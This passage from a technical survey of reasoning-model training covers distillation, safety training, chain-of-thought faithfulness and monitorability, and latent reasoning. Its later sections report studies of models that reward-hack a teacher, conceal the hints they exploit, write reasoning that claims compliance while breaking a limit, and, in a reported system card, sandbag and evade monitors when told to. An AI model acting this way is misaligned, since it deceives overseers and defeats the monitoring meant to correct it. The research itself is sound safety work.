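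With this weighting, Qwen3-1.7B-Base reached 38.3% on the puzzles after reinforcement learning, compared with 13.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. The largest gain in mathematics is less convincing. A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 went from 5% to 35% on AIME 2025 with eight attempts per problem. The 5% baseline looks far too low, because *Scaling Reasoning Efficiently via Relaxed On-Policy Distillation* (Ko, Abdali and colleagues, 2026) reports 22.7% for the same model with one attempt and no further training.

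### On-policy distillation

A weakness of fine-tuning on a teacher's traces is that the model becomes more likely to stray from the kind of text it trained on as it writes longer traces. If it has a 0.1% chance of straying at each token, it will complete a 500-token solution without straying about 61% of the time, but a 5,000-token trace only about 0.7% of the time (0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰).

On-policy distillation deals with this by having the teacher mark the student's own text:

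1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the response and calculates, for each token, the probability that it would have written that token after the same preceding text. It doesn't write anything itself.
3. The algorithm compares this probability with the student's.
4. Training raises the probability of tokens that the teacher considers more likely than the student does, and lowers the probability of the others. The student then writes new responses, and the process repeats.

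The score for each token is

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Suppose the student answers 5 + 2 × 3 with "5 + 2 = 7, and 7 × 3 = 21". It gave the first "5" a probability of 0.6, while the teacher, which would usually start with the multiplication, gave it 0.03. That token scores log(0.03/0.6), or about −3.0. After "5 + 2 =", both models give 7 a high probability, so its score is close to zero. Training therefore discourages the student from starting with the addition but has little effect on its arithmetic.

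Averaged over the tokens the student might write, the score is the negative of the reverse KL divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{student}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}) = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{student}}(v) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{student}}(v)}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(v)}$$

where v runs over the vocabulary and each probability depends on the text so far. Training on these scores therefore pulls the student towards the teacher at the places the student actually reaches. As *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) points out, developers can turn GRPO into this method by changing one line, which replaces the advantage from the group of responses with the score for each token.

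Alibaba's Qwen3 report (2025) has the best-known comparison of on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning. Both methods started from the same 8-billion-parameter student, which had already learned from teachers' responses and scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours. On-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% and took about 1,800. These GPU-hour totals exclude training the teacher, which has to happen first.

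Ko and colleagues found the same order with the 1.5-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1. Its average score on six mathematics tests was 44.4 at the start, 47.8 after GRPO, 51.5 after fine-tuning on a 7-billion-parameter teacher's responses and 54.4 after on-policy distillation from that teacher.

### Distillation before reinforcement learning

On-policy distillation can also replace fine-tuning as preparation for reinforcement learning. Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RL Starts before RL*, prepared Qwen3-8B in different ways, using Qwen3-32B as the teacher, and then applied the same reinforcement learning to each version. The scores are averages over eight tests.

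| Preparation | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5 | 51.9 |
| SFT on the teacher's correct responses | 37.8 | 47.5 |
| On-policy distillation | 37.0 | 59.2 |

Before reinforcement learning, the three versions were almost level, with the fine-tuned one slightly ahead. Afterwards it was last, behind even the version with no preparation. Qwen3-8B could already solve about 80% of a sample of the training problems within 64 attempts, so it needed a teacher's solutions much less than Llama-3.1-8B did. That may be why fine-tuning did worse here than in the results of Limozin and colleagues, where it worked well as a first stage.

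Fine-tuning may also have left too little variety in the model's outputs. At words typical of reasoning, the fine-tuned model's next-token predictions were much more concentrated than those of the other two versions, so it probably tried fewer alternatives during reinforcement learning. The share of problems solved in 64 attempts couldn't explain the result, because it was 80.4% with no preparation and 80.0% after on-policy distillation, yet the final scores were 7 points apart. This measure worked well for Kang and colleagues, but it evidently doesn't capture everything that makes a model a good starting point for reinforcement learning.

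Dong and colleagues also compared reverse KL with forward KL, which swaps the two models in the formula and averages over the teacher's outputs instead of the student's. Suppose the teacher uses each of two methods half the time, and the student almost always uses one of them. The reverse KL can't exceed log 2, or 0.69, because the student mostly writes what the teacher also writes often. The forward KL keeps growing as the student uses the other method less, from 1.6 when it uses that method 1% of the time to 3.9 at 0.01%. Forward KL therefore puts more pressure on the student to keep both methods.

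In a test on models that also read images, reverse KL scored higher than forward KL before reinforcement learning (60.7 to 60.2) but lower afterwards (63.0 to 64.9). Keeping alternatives, as forward KL does, seems to help only when a later training stage can select among them.

### Merging specialist teachers

Training one model on many skills in turn often makes it worse at some of them. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, calls this the see-saw effect and describes a way round it. The model has 309 billion parameters and uses 15 billion for each token. Its post-training has three stages:

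1. Fine-tuning on millions of examples, written by earlier in-house specialist models, gives it a general foundation.
2. Separate copies become specialists through reinforcement learning in areas such as mathematics, coding, web search and safety.
3. The fine-tuned model from stage 1 becomes the student. It writes its own responses, and the specialist for each prompt's subject scores every token by on-policy distillation.

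By default, the developers also combine the teacher's score with an ordinary reward for the answer, so the student isn't limited to copying. A teacher can be a fine-tuned model, a model trained with reinforcement learning, or a copy of the student from before stage 3.

| Test | Student before merging | Best teacher | Student after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
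| LiveCodeBench | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 (the student itself) | 86.2 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

The merged model beat the best teacher on 8 of the 12 tests in the full comparison, including all the mathematics and programming contests. But on web search it made only a third of the improvement needed to match its best teacher, and it got worse at creative writing, so the results don't support the report's claim that merging preserves peak performance in every area.

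The pattern spread quickly. DeepSeek-V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models also use it, according to Lambert. DeepSeek-V4 has more than ten teachers and compares their probabilities with the student's across the whole vocabulary, not just for the token the student wrote, as *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains. This gives a more exact signal but takes more memory. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes a compromise that has four teachers and uses forward KL on the teacher's 32 most likely tokens, with the rest grouped together. MiMo-V2.5, the successor to Xiaomi's model, uses a frozen copy of the student as the teacher on prompts where the specialists would push the student into unfamiliar text.

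### When on-policy distillation fails

A teacher may write well and still be bad at scoring its student's text. When Ko and colleagues replaced their teacher with Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning, which comes from a different model family, the student's average fell from 44.4 to 35.1, although the teacher itself reached 64.5. They traced such failures to a small number of extreme token scores. With the standard method, the 1% of tokens with the most negative scores accounted for over 95% of the size of the early updates. Limiting how negative a score could be, and concentrating later training on tokens where the student was uncertain, raised the result with this teacher to 47.0, still only slightly above where the student began.

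Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, examined a run in which Qwen3-4B taught the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The training loss fell smoothly, as in a healthy run, but 99.4% of the student's responses to AIME problems hit the length limit, and 38% were severely repetitive. The teacher almost never wrote long, repetitive responses, but it gave such responses its best scores, probably because repetitive text is easy to predict. The researchers regard this as reward hacking with the teacher as the reward model. Ignoring responses that hit the limit raised accuracy by about 3 points, and fine-tuning the student first also helped.

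Even successful runs didn't teach the student to solve new problems. Cui and colleagues used two teachers that other developers had made by applying reinforcement learning to the same model as the student. Training with one of them raised the student's AIME accuracy from 20.9% to 37.1%. But given enough attempts, the original student could solve 73 of the problems, while the two trained versions solved 65 and 63, all of which the original could also solve. The choice of teachers may explain this, since reinforcement learning often makes a model more reliable without widening the range of problems it can solve. A teacher trained differently might be able to teach the student more.

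A teacher model with higher benchmark scores can still improve a student less. In *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Motwani and colleagues (2026) gave the same students either a teacher made from a similar model by reinforcement learning or a larger DeepSeek model with higher benchmark scores. The students improved substantially with the first kind of teacher and hardly at all with the second. The larger models' strongest corrections fell more often on digits and technical details, while those of the teachers trained with reinforcement learning fell on the openings of sentences and on decisions about what to do next. The larger models' corrections also translated less efficiently into changes to the student's weights.

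Hong and colleagues found that on-policy distillation works much better for a weak student model that has first trained on the teacher's own text. This preparation hardly changed accuracy by itself, but it led to gains on AIME after distillation, at up to 32 attempts per problem. Corrections help little until the student can write usable solutions, which is a good reason for Xiaomi to fine-tune its model before merging.

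### Reasoning about safety rules

Developers have used the same combination of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to teach models to reason about what they should refuse. Guan and colleagues (2024) developed the best-known version, deliberative alignment, for OpenAI's o-series models. This method teaches the model the text of the safety rules and how to apply them, whereas earlier safety training left models to infer the rules from examples of good responses.

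First, a reasoning model answers risky prompts that include the relevant rules, and discusses those rules in its chain of thought. A judging model that also has the rules discards poor responses. The researchers then delete the rules from the prompts and fine-tune on the remaining examples, so the model has to recall the rules without seeing them. *STaR* deletes its hints for the same reason.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the judge rewards answers that follow the rules. It doesn't see the chain of thought, because rewarding the reasoning directly might teach the model to write reasoning that only looks acceptable. OpenAI's o1, trained this way, was harder to trick into harmful answers than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless requests.

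### The safety tax

Safety training can also damage reasoning if it comes after reasoning training and teaches a different way of responding. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model itself fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, for five passes on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. They compared two data sets: DirectRefusal, where every response had the same short piece of reasoning followed by a refusal, and SafeChain, where the responses had long reasoning traces. The table shows average accuracy on AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and MATH-500, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions that received a harmful answer.

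| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training had made the model much less safe. DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than before it had any reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions. The measure of harm is broad, and the questions it covers include what "the f word" is in Spanish.

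Huang and colleagues say the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but their experiment supports a narrower conclusion. Their safety stage was supervised fine-tuning on off-policy data with no mathematics mixed in, which is a likely cause of forgetting. Five passes through examples with identical short reasoning could easily teach a model to stop reasoning early on every question. When they trained a DeepSeek student on SafeChain, which was written by a model with a similar style, accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell by only one point. But harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%, so familiar data didn't remove the trade-off.

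DeepSeek avoided this kind of loss by training R1 for both goals together. The last stage rewarded correct answers as well as safety and helpfulness, and R1's AIME score rose slightly. Training for safety first can also lead to a loss. Tülu 3 learned most of its refusals during fine-tuning. DPO and RLVR then raised the 8-billion-parameter model's MATH score from 31.5 to 43.7, but its safety score fell from 93.1 to 85.5.

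## Does a trained model use the reasoning it writes?

The steps a model writes before an answer may have produced that answer, or the model may have reached it some other way. We can't tell which from the fact that training raised accuracy. Models rely heavily on their written reasoning for some tasks and hardly at all for others. Reinforcement learning on checked answers can weaken this reliance when a model can do the task without writing anything.

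### Faithfulness

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. This is hard to check directly because the model's computation consists of a huge number of internal values that researchers can only partly interpret. Many experiments therefore test the narrower question of whether the answer depends on the written steps. This is separate from whether a reader could reach the answer from those steps.

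Suppose a model has to rotate a grid of numbers and then crop it. It might write out every intermediate grid even though it could have given the answer without them. A reader could follow this reasoning, but the answer wouldn't depend on it. Or the model might write a few cryptic notes that it needs to get the answer right but that nobody else could follow.

### Cutting the reasoning short

A simple way to test whether a model depends on its written reasoning is to cut off the end of the trace, make the model answer at once and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the model must work out what share of a population has at least four televisions, given that 30% own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model restates the figures, multiplies 0.24 by 0.3 and gets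 7.2%. If it still chooses 7.2% when the trace stops before the multiplication, writing out that step probably made no difference. A different answer would mean that the model needed the step.

The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning. When they changed 24% to 20%, the model went on to calculate 6%, which wasn't one of the options. It then chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%, so its answer changed with the altered reasoning.

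The tests used a 175-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF. The reasoning changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. How much the answers depended on the reasoning had little to do with how much the reasoning improved accuracy. On a set of logic questions, writing steps raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the answers depended on the steps more than they did in any other task except algebra. Larger models generally depended less on their reasoning, perhaps because they could answer more of the questions without it.

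Cutting a reasoning trace at only one point can be misleading. If a model finds the answer halfway through a trace and spends the rest checking it, removing the second half doesn't change the answer, even though the model needed the first half to find it. Researchers therefore cut each trace at many points.

### Measuring dependence and sufficiency

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, used truncation to study what RLVR does to reasoning. (They are a different team from the one behind the survey on supervised fine-tuning.) Their measure of dependence, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), compares the probability of the model's final answer after the full trace with its probability after each shortened version:

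$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

T is the number of tokens in the trace, and p_k is the probability of the answer when the model has only the first k of them. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.95 after the full trace. Using natural logarithms, a shortened trace that gives the answer a probability of 0.20 contributes 0.33, while one that gives it 0.90 contributes only 0.005. A CIR near zero means the model would have given the same answer almost from the start.

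The other measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether a reader could get the answer from the trace. The researchers delete the answer from the trace and ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to work it out twice, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if both attempts give the same answer and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because a trace can pass without containing every necessary step. Using a second model as the reader gave almost the same scores.

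### What happened on 40 tasks

Yu and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B separately on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises whose answers a program can check. They used GRPO, with 20,000 examples per task and up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning per response.

Accuracy generally rose, but CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR fell on 17. By the end, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. On a task that involved transforming a grid of numbers, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a general plan with no intermediate grids. On one logic puzzle, a Llama model's entire trace became "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its prompt.

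To test whether the reasoning helped, the researchers trained other copies of the Qwen model to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the copies without reasoning scored about 5 percentage points higher on average. On the remaining tasks, the models with reasoning scored 18 points higher. The tasks with low scores were therefore mostly ones the model could learn without written steps, and rewarding the answer did not train it to keep those steps useful.

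CIR and SR rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points, and both often fell on the others. They also rose on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, where accuracy improved by 45 points, from 11% to 56%. CIR rose there from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. The decline on many puzzles is therefore weak evidence about the long mathematical traces of models like DeepSeek-R1, which come from much larger models and harder problems.

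Tasks with higher CIR and SR before training also tended to have higher scores afterwards, especially for SR. Results for other small models were similar overall, although Qwen2.5-7B ended with clearer reasoning on more tasks.

### A few good examples or an added reward

Reinforcement learning builds on what a model already does, so Yu and colleagues tried giving the model better reasoning to start from. They chose eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero. They asked o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to write solutions as if teaching a student. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on the reasoning in these solutions, leaving out the separate final answers, and then applied the same reinforcement learning. The table gives approximate scores at the end of training.

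| Example traces per task | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Even two examples made a difference, and 64 were about as good as 512 for CIR. On the grid task, the model now wrote out each intermediate grid. Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without examples but reached roughly 50–63% with the larger sets. The examples may have taught the model how to solve the puzzles as well as how to write about them, so its greater use of written steps may not explain all of the gain.

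The other remedy needs no examples from a stronger model. During reinforcement learning, the researchers added each response's CIR or SR score to the reward for a correct answer. Adding either score generally raised both, and final accuracy stayed about the same as with the ordinary reward. Because a model could raise its SR score by copying the question into its reasoning, they also used a stricter version that removes restatements of the question, and the scores still improved. On tasks the model could hardly do, the added rewards didn't reliably raise accuracy, since they contain no information about how to solve the problem.

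*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) supports a similar approach, concluding that training can encourage faithful reasoning. It defines reasoning as faithful when it carries the information needed for the answer, so that the model doesn't go straight from the prompt to the answer.

### Fine-tuning without reasoning

Supervised fine-tuning can also weaken the link between a model's reasoning and its answers. In 2024, Lobo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on medical or common-sense questions without worked solutions. When they cut off the written reasoning after 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps, the tuned models gave their original answers more often than the model did before tuning. They reached the same conclusion when they replaced the later steps with filler text and when they varied the number of trainable weights.

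Fine-tuning hardly changed the results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Lobo and colleagues suggest that larger models need smaller adjustments to learn a new task. GPT-4 may also have relied less on its written reasoning to begin with, leaving less reliance for fine-tuning to reduce, because its answers were already fairly stable when most of the reasoning was missing.

Lobo and Yu probably got opposite results because their training data differed. Examples with only an answer give a model practice at answering without steps, while good reasoning traces give it practice at using them. The studies also used different models and tasks, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

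### Do models mention the hints they use?

A model's written reasoning can affect its answer but omit something else that also affected it. To test for this, researchers ask a multiple-choice question twice, adding a hint the second time that points to a wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, so the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

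Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) used six kinds of hint to test whether models mention what influenced their answers. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The traces that left out the hint were longer on average, so the omissions weren't due to brevity. Reinforcement learning on final answers modestly increased how often models mentioned the hints, but the gains then levelled off. When this training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so in under 2% of cases.

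These rates are low, but they may be higher than those of models without reasoning training. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that three reasoning models described the influence of such cues much more reliably than all the non-reasoning models they tested, including GPT-4o. They also found some evidence that training with reward models makes responses less faithful, which might explain part of the difference.

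In 2026, Young repeated the hint test on 12 open reasoning models, using 498 questions. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of this variation. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think acknowledged the hint in 81.0% of cases, while QwQ-32B, which is the same size, did so in 56.3%. Differences in training are a plausible reason, but the models differed in too many ways to identify which part of training mattered.

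Models also acknowledged some kinds of hint far more often than others. They acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own choice in an earlier conversation.

The higher figures don't show that models have become more faithful since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young attributes this to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible changes to the model. Young's overall rate for the same 12 models rose from 69.7% to 82.6% under a different classification method.

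Someone who sees only the final response would miss most of these acknowledgements. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of reasoning traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of final responses did. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but final responses are usually much shorter and leave out most of the reasoning anyway.

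### Reading reasoning to oversee models

Companies increasingly use AI models as agents that write code and operate software. To catch harmful behaviour, people or automated monitors can read an agent's reasoning as well as check its actions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes cases in which models wrote statements such as "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw. Written reasoning can also show that a model has recognised a test, or that a broken tool caused a failure. But if the reasoning looks harmless because it omits what drives the model's behaviour, it may give overseers false confidence.

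Korbak and colleagues warn that rewarding or penalising the content of the reasoning can make it less informative. Anthropic (2025) confirmed in a note added to its report on Claude Opus 4.5 that it had continued to avoid training on the model's chain of thought. The rewards that Yu and colleagues added in their experiments also act on the reasoning. These rewards improved the two measured properties, but separate tests are needed to show whether they help a monitor detect misbehaviour.

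Faithful reasoning may still be hard to evaluate. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model look for security flaws in code. They found a direction in the model's internal activity associated with identifying a flaw. Removing the activity along this direction changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while doing the same for random directions changed it in 5 to 11. This is some evidence that the stated reasoning was connected to the answer.

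A panel of three OpenAI models then graded the analyses as correct, partly correct or incorrect. Although the panel had the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and a reference answer, its grades matched human labels only 42% of the time. Grading every analysis as correct would have matched 53%. In one case, the panel accepted a technically impossible explanation of a memory error. Two human experts agreed with each other far more closely than the panel agreed with either of them, which suggests the task was difficult but feasible.

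Flawed rewards can also make reasoning less useful for oversight, even if training doesn't reward the reasoning itself. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open models on tasks where the reward conflicted with the instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but responses that exceeded it earned a higher reward. Models wrote up to three times the permitted length while still writing in their reasoning about staying within the limit. Across all the tasks, a monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the responses that exploited the reward.

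Yan and Hewitt reduced the problem without telling the model's trainers what the flaw was. They had a language model compare responses that earned different rewards and describe what seemed to earn a higher reward. They added this description to the prompts during training, and the models began to discuss the actual reward in their reasoning. Detection scores rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure.

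Training models to reason more briefly can remove information too. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded GPT-OSS-120B for shorter traces on science questions. After 200 steps, the average rating for how completely and clearly the reasoning explained the response had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. To recover the lost information, they sampled n traces for each prompt, each followed by its own output, and rewarded each trace for how well it predicted that output:

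$$r_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\,\log \frac{p_{ii}}{(p_{i1} + \dots + p_{in})/n}$$

Here p_ik is the probability of output i after trace k, and Lᵢ is the number of tokens in output i. Suppose a one-token output has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of three others. The average over the four traces is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.9/0.3), or 1.10. If the output is equally likely after all four traces, the reward is zero. The researchers focused this training on the least informative traces and limited how much the outputs after a given trace could change. On the science questions, the training recovered 56% of the lost rating while keeping 80% of the reduction in length.

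Evidence from the strongest current models suggests that overseeing a model by reading its reasoning is becoming harder. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. It has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that the decline held at most response lengths. When testers instructed Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing and sometimes evaded them on sabotage tasks. These results come largely from tests in which Astra was told to evade monitoring, and it was less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security rules overall.

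### Hard tasks need written steps

The main reply to these doubts is that models need their written reasoning for some tasks. Korbak and colleagues argue that because a transformer has a limited number of layers, it must use the text to work through a long enough chain of dependent steps. They expect people to be able to understand that text by default, because models learn to use language from human writing.

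The results of Yu and colleagues fit this argument. Reinforcement learning made the model use its written steps more in hard mathematics and less in puzzles it could solve directly. Hint tests provide little evidence about hard tasks, because copying a suggested answer takes almost no reasoning. Exceeding a word limit also takes almost no reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides encoded reasoning in ordinary text, and suggests that the model's ability to evade monitors may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

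A model that needs written steps to do a task must put some of the necessary information in the text, but not necessarily all of it. For example, it could write out its technical working and leave out why it chose its goal. Some harmful actions also require little planning, especially when an agent already has access to important systems. A task that requires written steps today may not require them later if models learn to do more of the work internally.

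## Can a model learn to carry out steps without writing them?

A small model can learn to multiply two nine-digit numbers without writing any of the working, which would take about 250 tokens. Training starts with the steps written out and gradually removes them. The method works less well on word problems, and the depth of the network limits what it can achieve. Other methods get around that limit by passing internal results through the layers again without turning them into words, but people can't read this reasoning.

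### Removing the steps a few at a time

*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) introduced a method called stepwise internalisation. The model first learns from full solutions. As training continues, the researchers gradually delete tokens from the start of each solution until only the answer is left.

Take 12 × 34. Long multiplication gives 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360, which add up to 408. The researchers wrote every number backwards, which makes carrying easier, so 48 + 360 = 408 becomes 84 + 063 = 804. The question becomes "2 1 × 4 3 =", and the model learns to continue it as follows:

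| Stage | Target text |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 6 3 = 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 = 8 0 4 |
| 6 | = 8 0 4 |

By stage 2, the 48 has disappeared from the text, but it still contributes to the answer, so training favours weights that work it out internally. If x is the question, y the answer and z₁ to z_m the tokens of the steps, the loss after s deletions is

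$$-\log P(z_{s+1}, \dots, z_m, y \mid x)$$

Each deletion changes the task abruptly, and training can collapse. With seven-digit numbers, accuracy briefly fell to zero even in the successful run. Two precautions helped the model recover. The researchers reset the optimizer's stored statistics after every deletion, and about 2% of the time they deleted more tokens than planned, so that the model had already practised the next stage. Deleting 16 tokens per pass through the data instead of 8 made training fail. The random seed also mattered, since only one of two otherwise identical runs on nine-digit numbers succeeded.

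The table compares the method with training on answers alone and with writing out the steps. GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters, did all the multiplication.

| Task | Answers only | Steps gradually removed | Steps written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two 4-digit numbers | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| Two 5-digit numbers | 1% | 95% | 100% |
| Two 7-digit numbers | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| Two 9-digit numbers | 0% | 99% | 100% |
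| GSM8K, GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% |
| GSM8K, GPT-2 Medium | 17% | 35% | 44% |
| GSM8K, Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | 31% | 74% |
| GSM8K, Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% |

On nine-digit numbers, the model answered about 11 times as fast as when it wrote the steps. On word problems, Mistral 7B scored higher than the 44% GPT-4 got when it had to answer directly, but Mistral gained less than half as much as it would have from writing the steps. Phi-3 gained almost nothing.

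These word problems also had short solutions, with a median of about 20 tokens. DeepSeek-R1's mathematics samples average about 6,100 tokens, and removing that many at eight tokens per pass would take more than 760 passes through the data.

### Inside a model that multiplies

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) looked for the unwritten steps inside a network. They trained a tiny model to multiply four-digit numbers. It had two layers, each with four attention heads, the parts of a layer that fetch information from other tokens. The model got every test problem right when trained with stepwise internalisation, but under 1% when trained on answers alone. A 12-layer model trained on answers alone also got under 1% right.

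To see what the model has to calculate, number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0, and call them a and b. Digit k of the product, c_k, comes from a running total that includes the carry r from the previous digit:

$$\hat{c}_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = \hat{c}_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \lfloor \hat{c}_k / 10 \rfloor$$

For 12 × 34, the units are 2 × 4 = 8. The tens are 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the model should write 0 and carry 1. The hundreds are 1 × 3 plus the carried 1, which makes 4, so the answer is 408. With four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right depends on ten single-digit products.

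The successful model splits this work between its layers. In the first layer, each head looks at a pair of digits, and the layer stores information about their product at the current token's position. When the model is about to write a digit of the answer, heads in the second layer fetch the products it needs from those positions. For example, for the hundreds digit they fetch tens times tens and units times hundreds from the position of the second number's hundreds digit. Bai and colleagues could also estimate the running total from the model's internal activity with a linear formula. The estimates were much less accurate for the model trained on answers alone.

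That model got about 81% of individual digits right. It quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, then the third-lowest, but never the four in between. Its loss stopped falling even though only those four were left to improve. To check whether the model lacked the running total, the researchers added a second loss that trained it to predict the total at each digit. The two-layer model then reached 99% accuracy without ever training on written steps. The network was therefore large enough for the task, but training on answers alone had not produced the solution.

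The failure isn't universal. Bai and colleagues cite a 2-billion-parameter model that reached 95% through fine-tuning. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes their explanation that models have trouble learning to connect distant digits. It argues that the digits are far apart only because a transformer reads them in a single line. If the products are arranged in a grid, each step needs only its neighbours, and a model with 321 parameters can do the task. But the grid is specific to multiplication, and nobody knows in advance the right layout for an arbitrary word problem.

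### What depth allows

GPT-2 Small has only 12 layers, far fewer than the steps in a written nine-digit multiplication. It can still do the task because most of those steps don't depend on one another. The model can calculate all 81 single-digit products at once, at different positions in the text. It also writes its answer one digit at a time, starting with the ones digit, and runs through its layers again for each one.

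Stepwise internalisation can replace written steps with parallel calculations. It can't do this if each step needs the result of the one before and there are more steps than layers, however long the model trains. Even with multiplication, GPT-2 Small couldn't learn to do all the steps for 11-digit numbers without writing any. When it still wrote some steps, it was more than 70% accurate and four times as fast as when it wrote them all.

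Long serial calculations therefore need either written steps or a loop. One kind of loop feeds the last layer's output back in as the next input. Another, called a looped transformer or recurrent depth, runs the same block of layers several times before the model produces a token. If a model has eight ordinary layers and a block of four that runs eight times, each token passes through 40 layers, although the model stores the weights of only 12. Developers can also change the number of repetitions after training, but not the number of ordinary layers.

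### Reasoning in continuous states

When a model picks a token, it discards the rest of the information in its last layer's output. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought, a method in which the model uses its last layer's output vector directly as the next input, without picking a token. The paper calls each of these vectors a continuous thought. After a fixed number of them, the model returns to writing words.

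They trained it in stages, an idea they took from Deng and colleagues. The model starts with written solutions, and each stage replaces one more written step with continuous thoughts. The loss covers only the remaining text, so a continuous thought only has to help the model predict what comes next and doesn't have to match the step it replaces.

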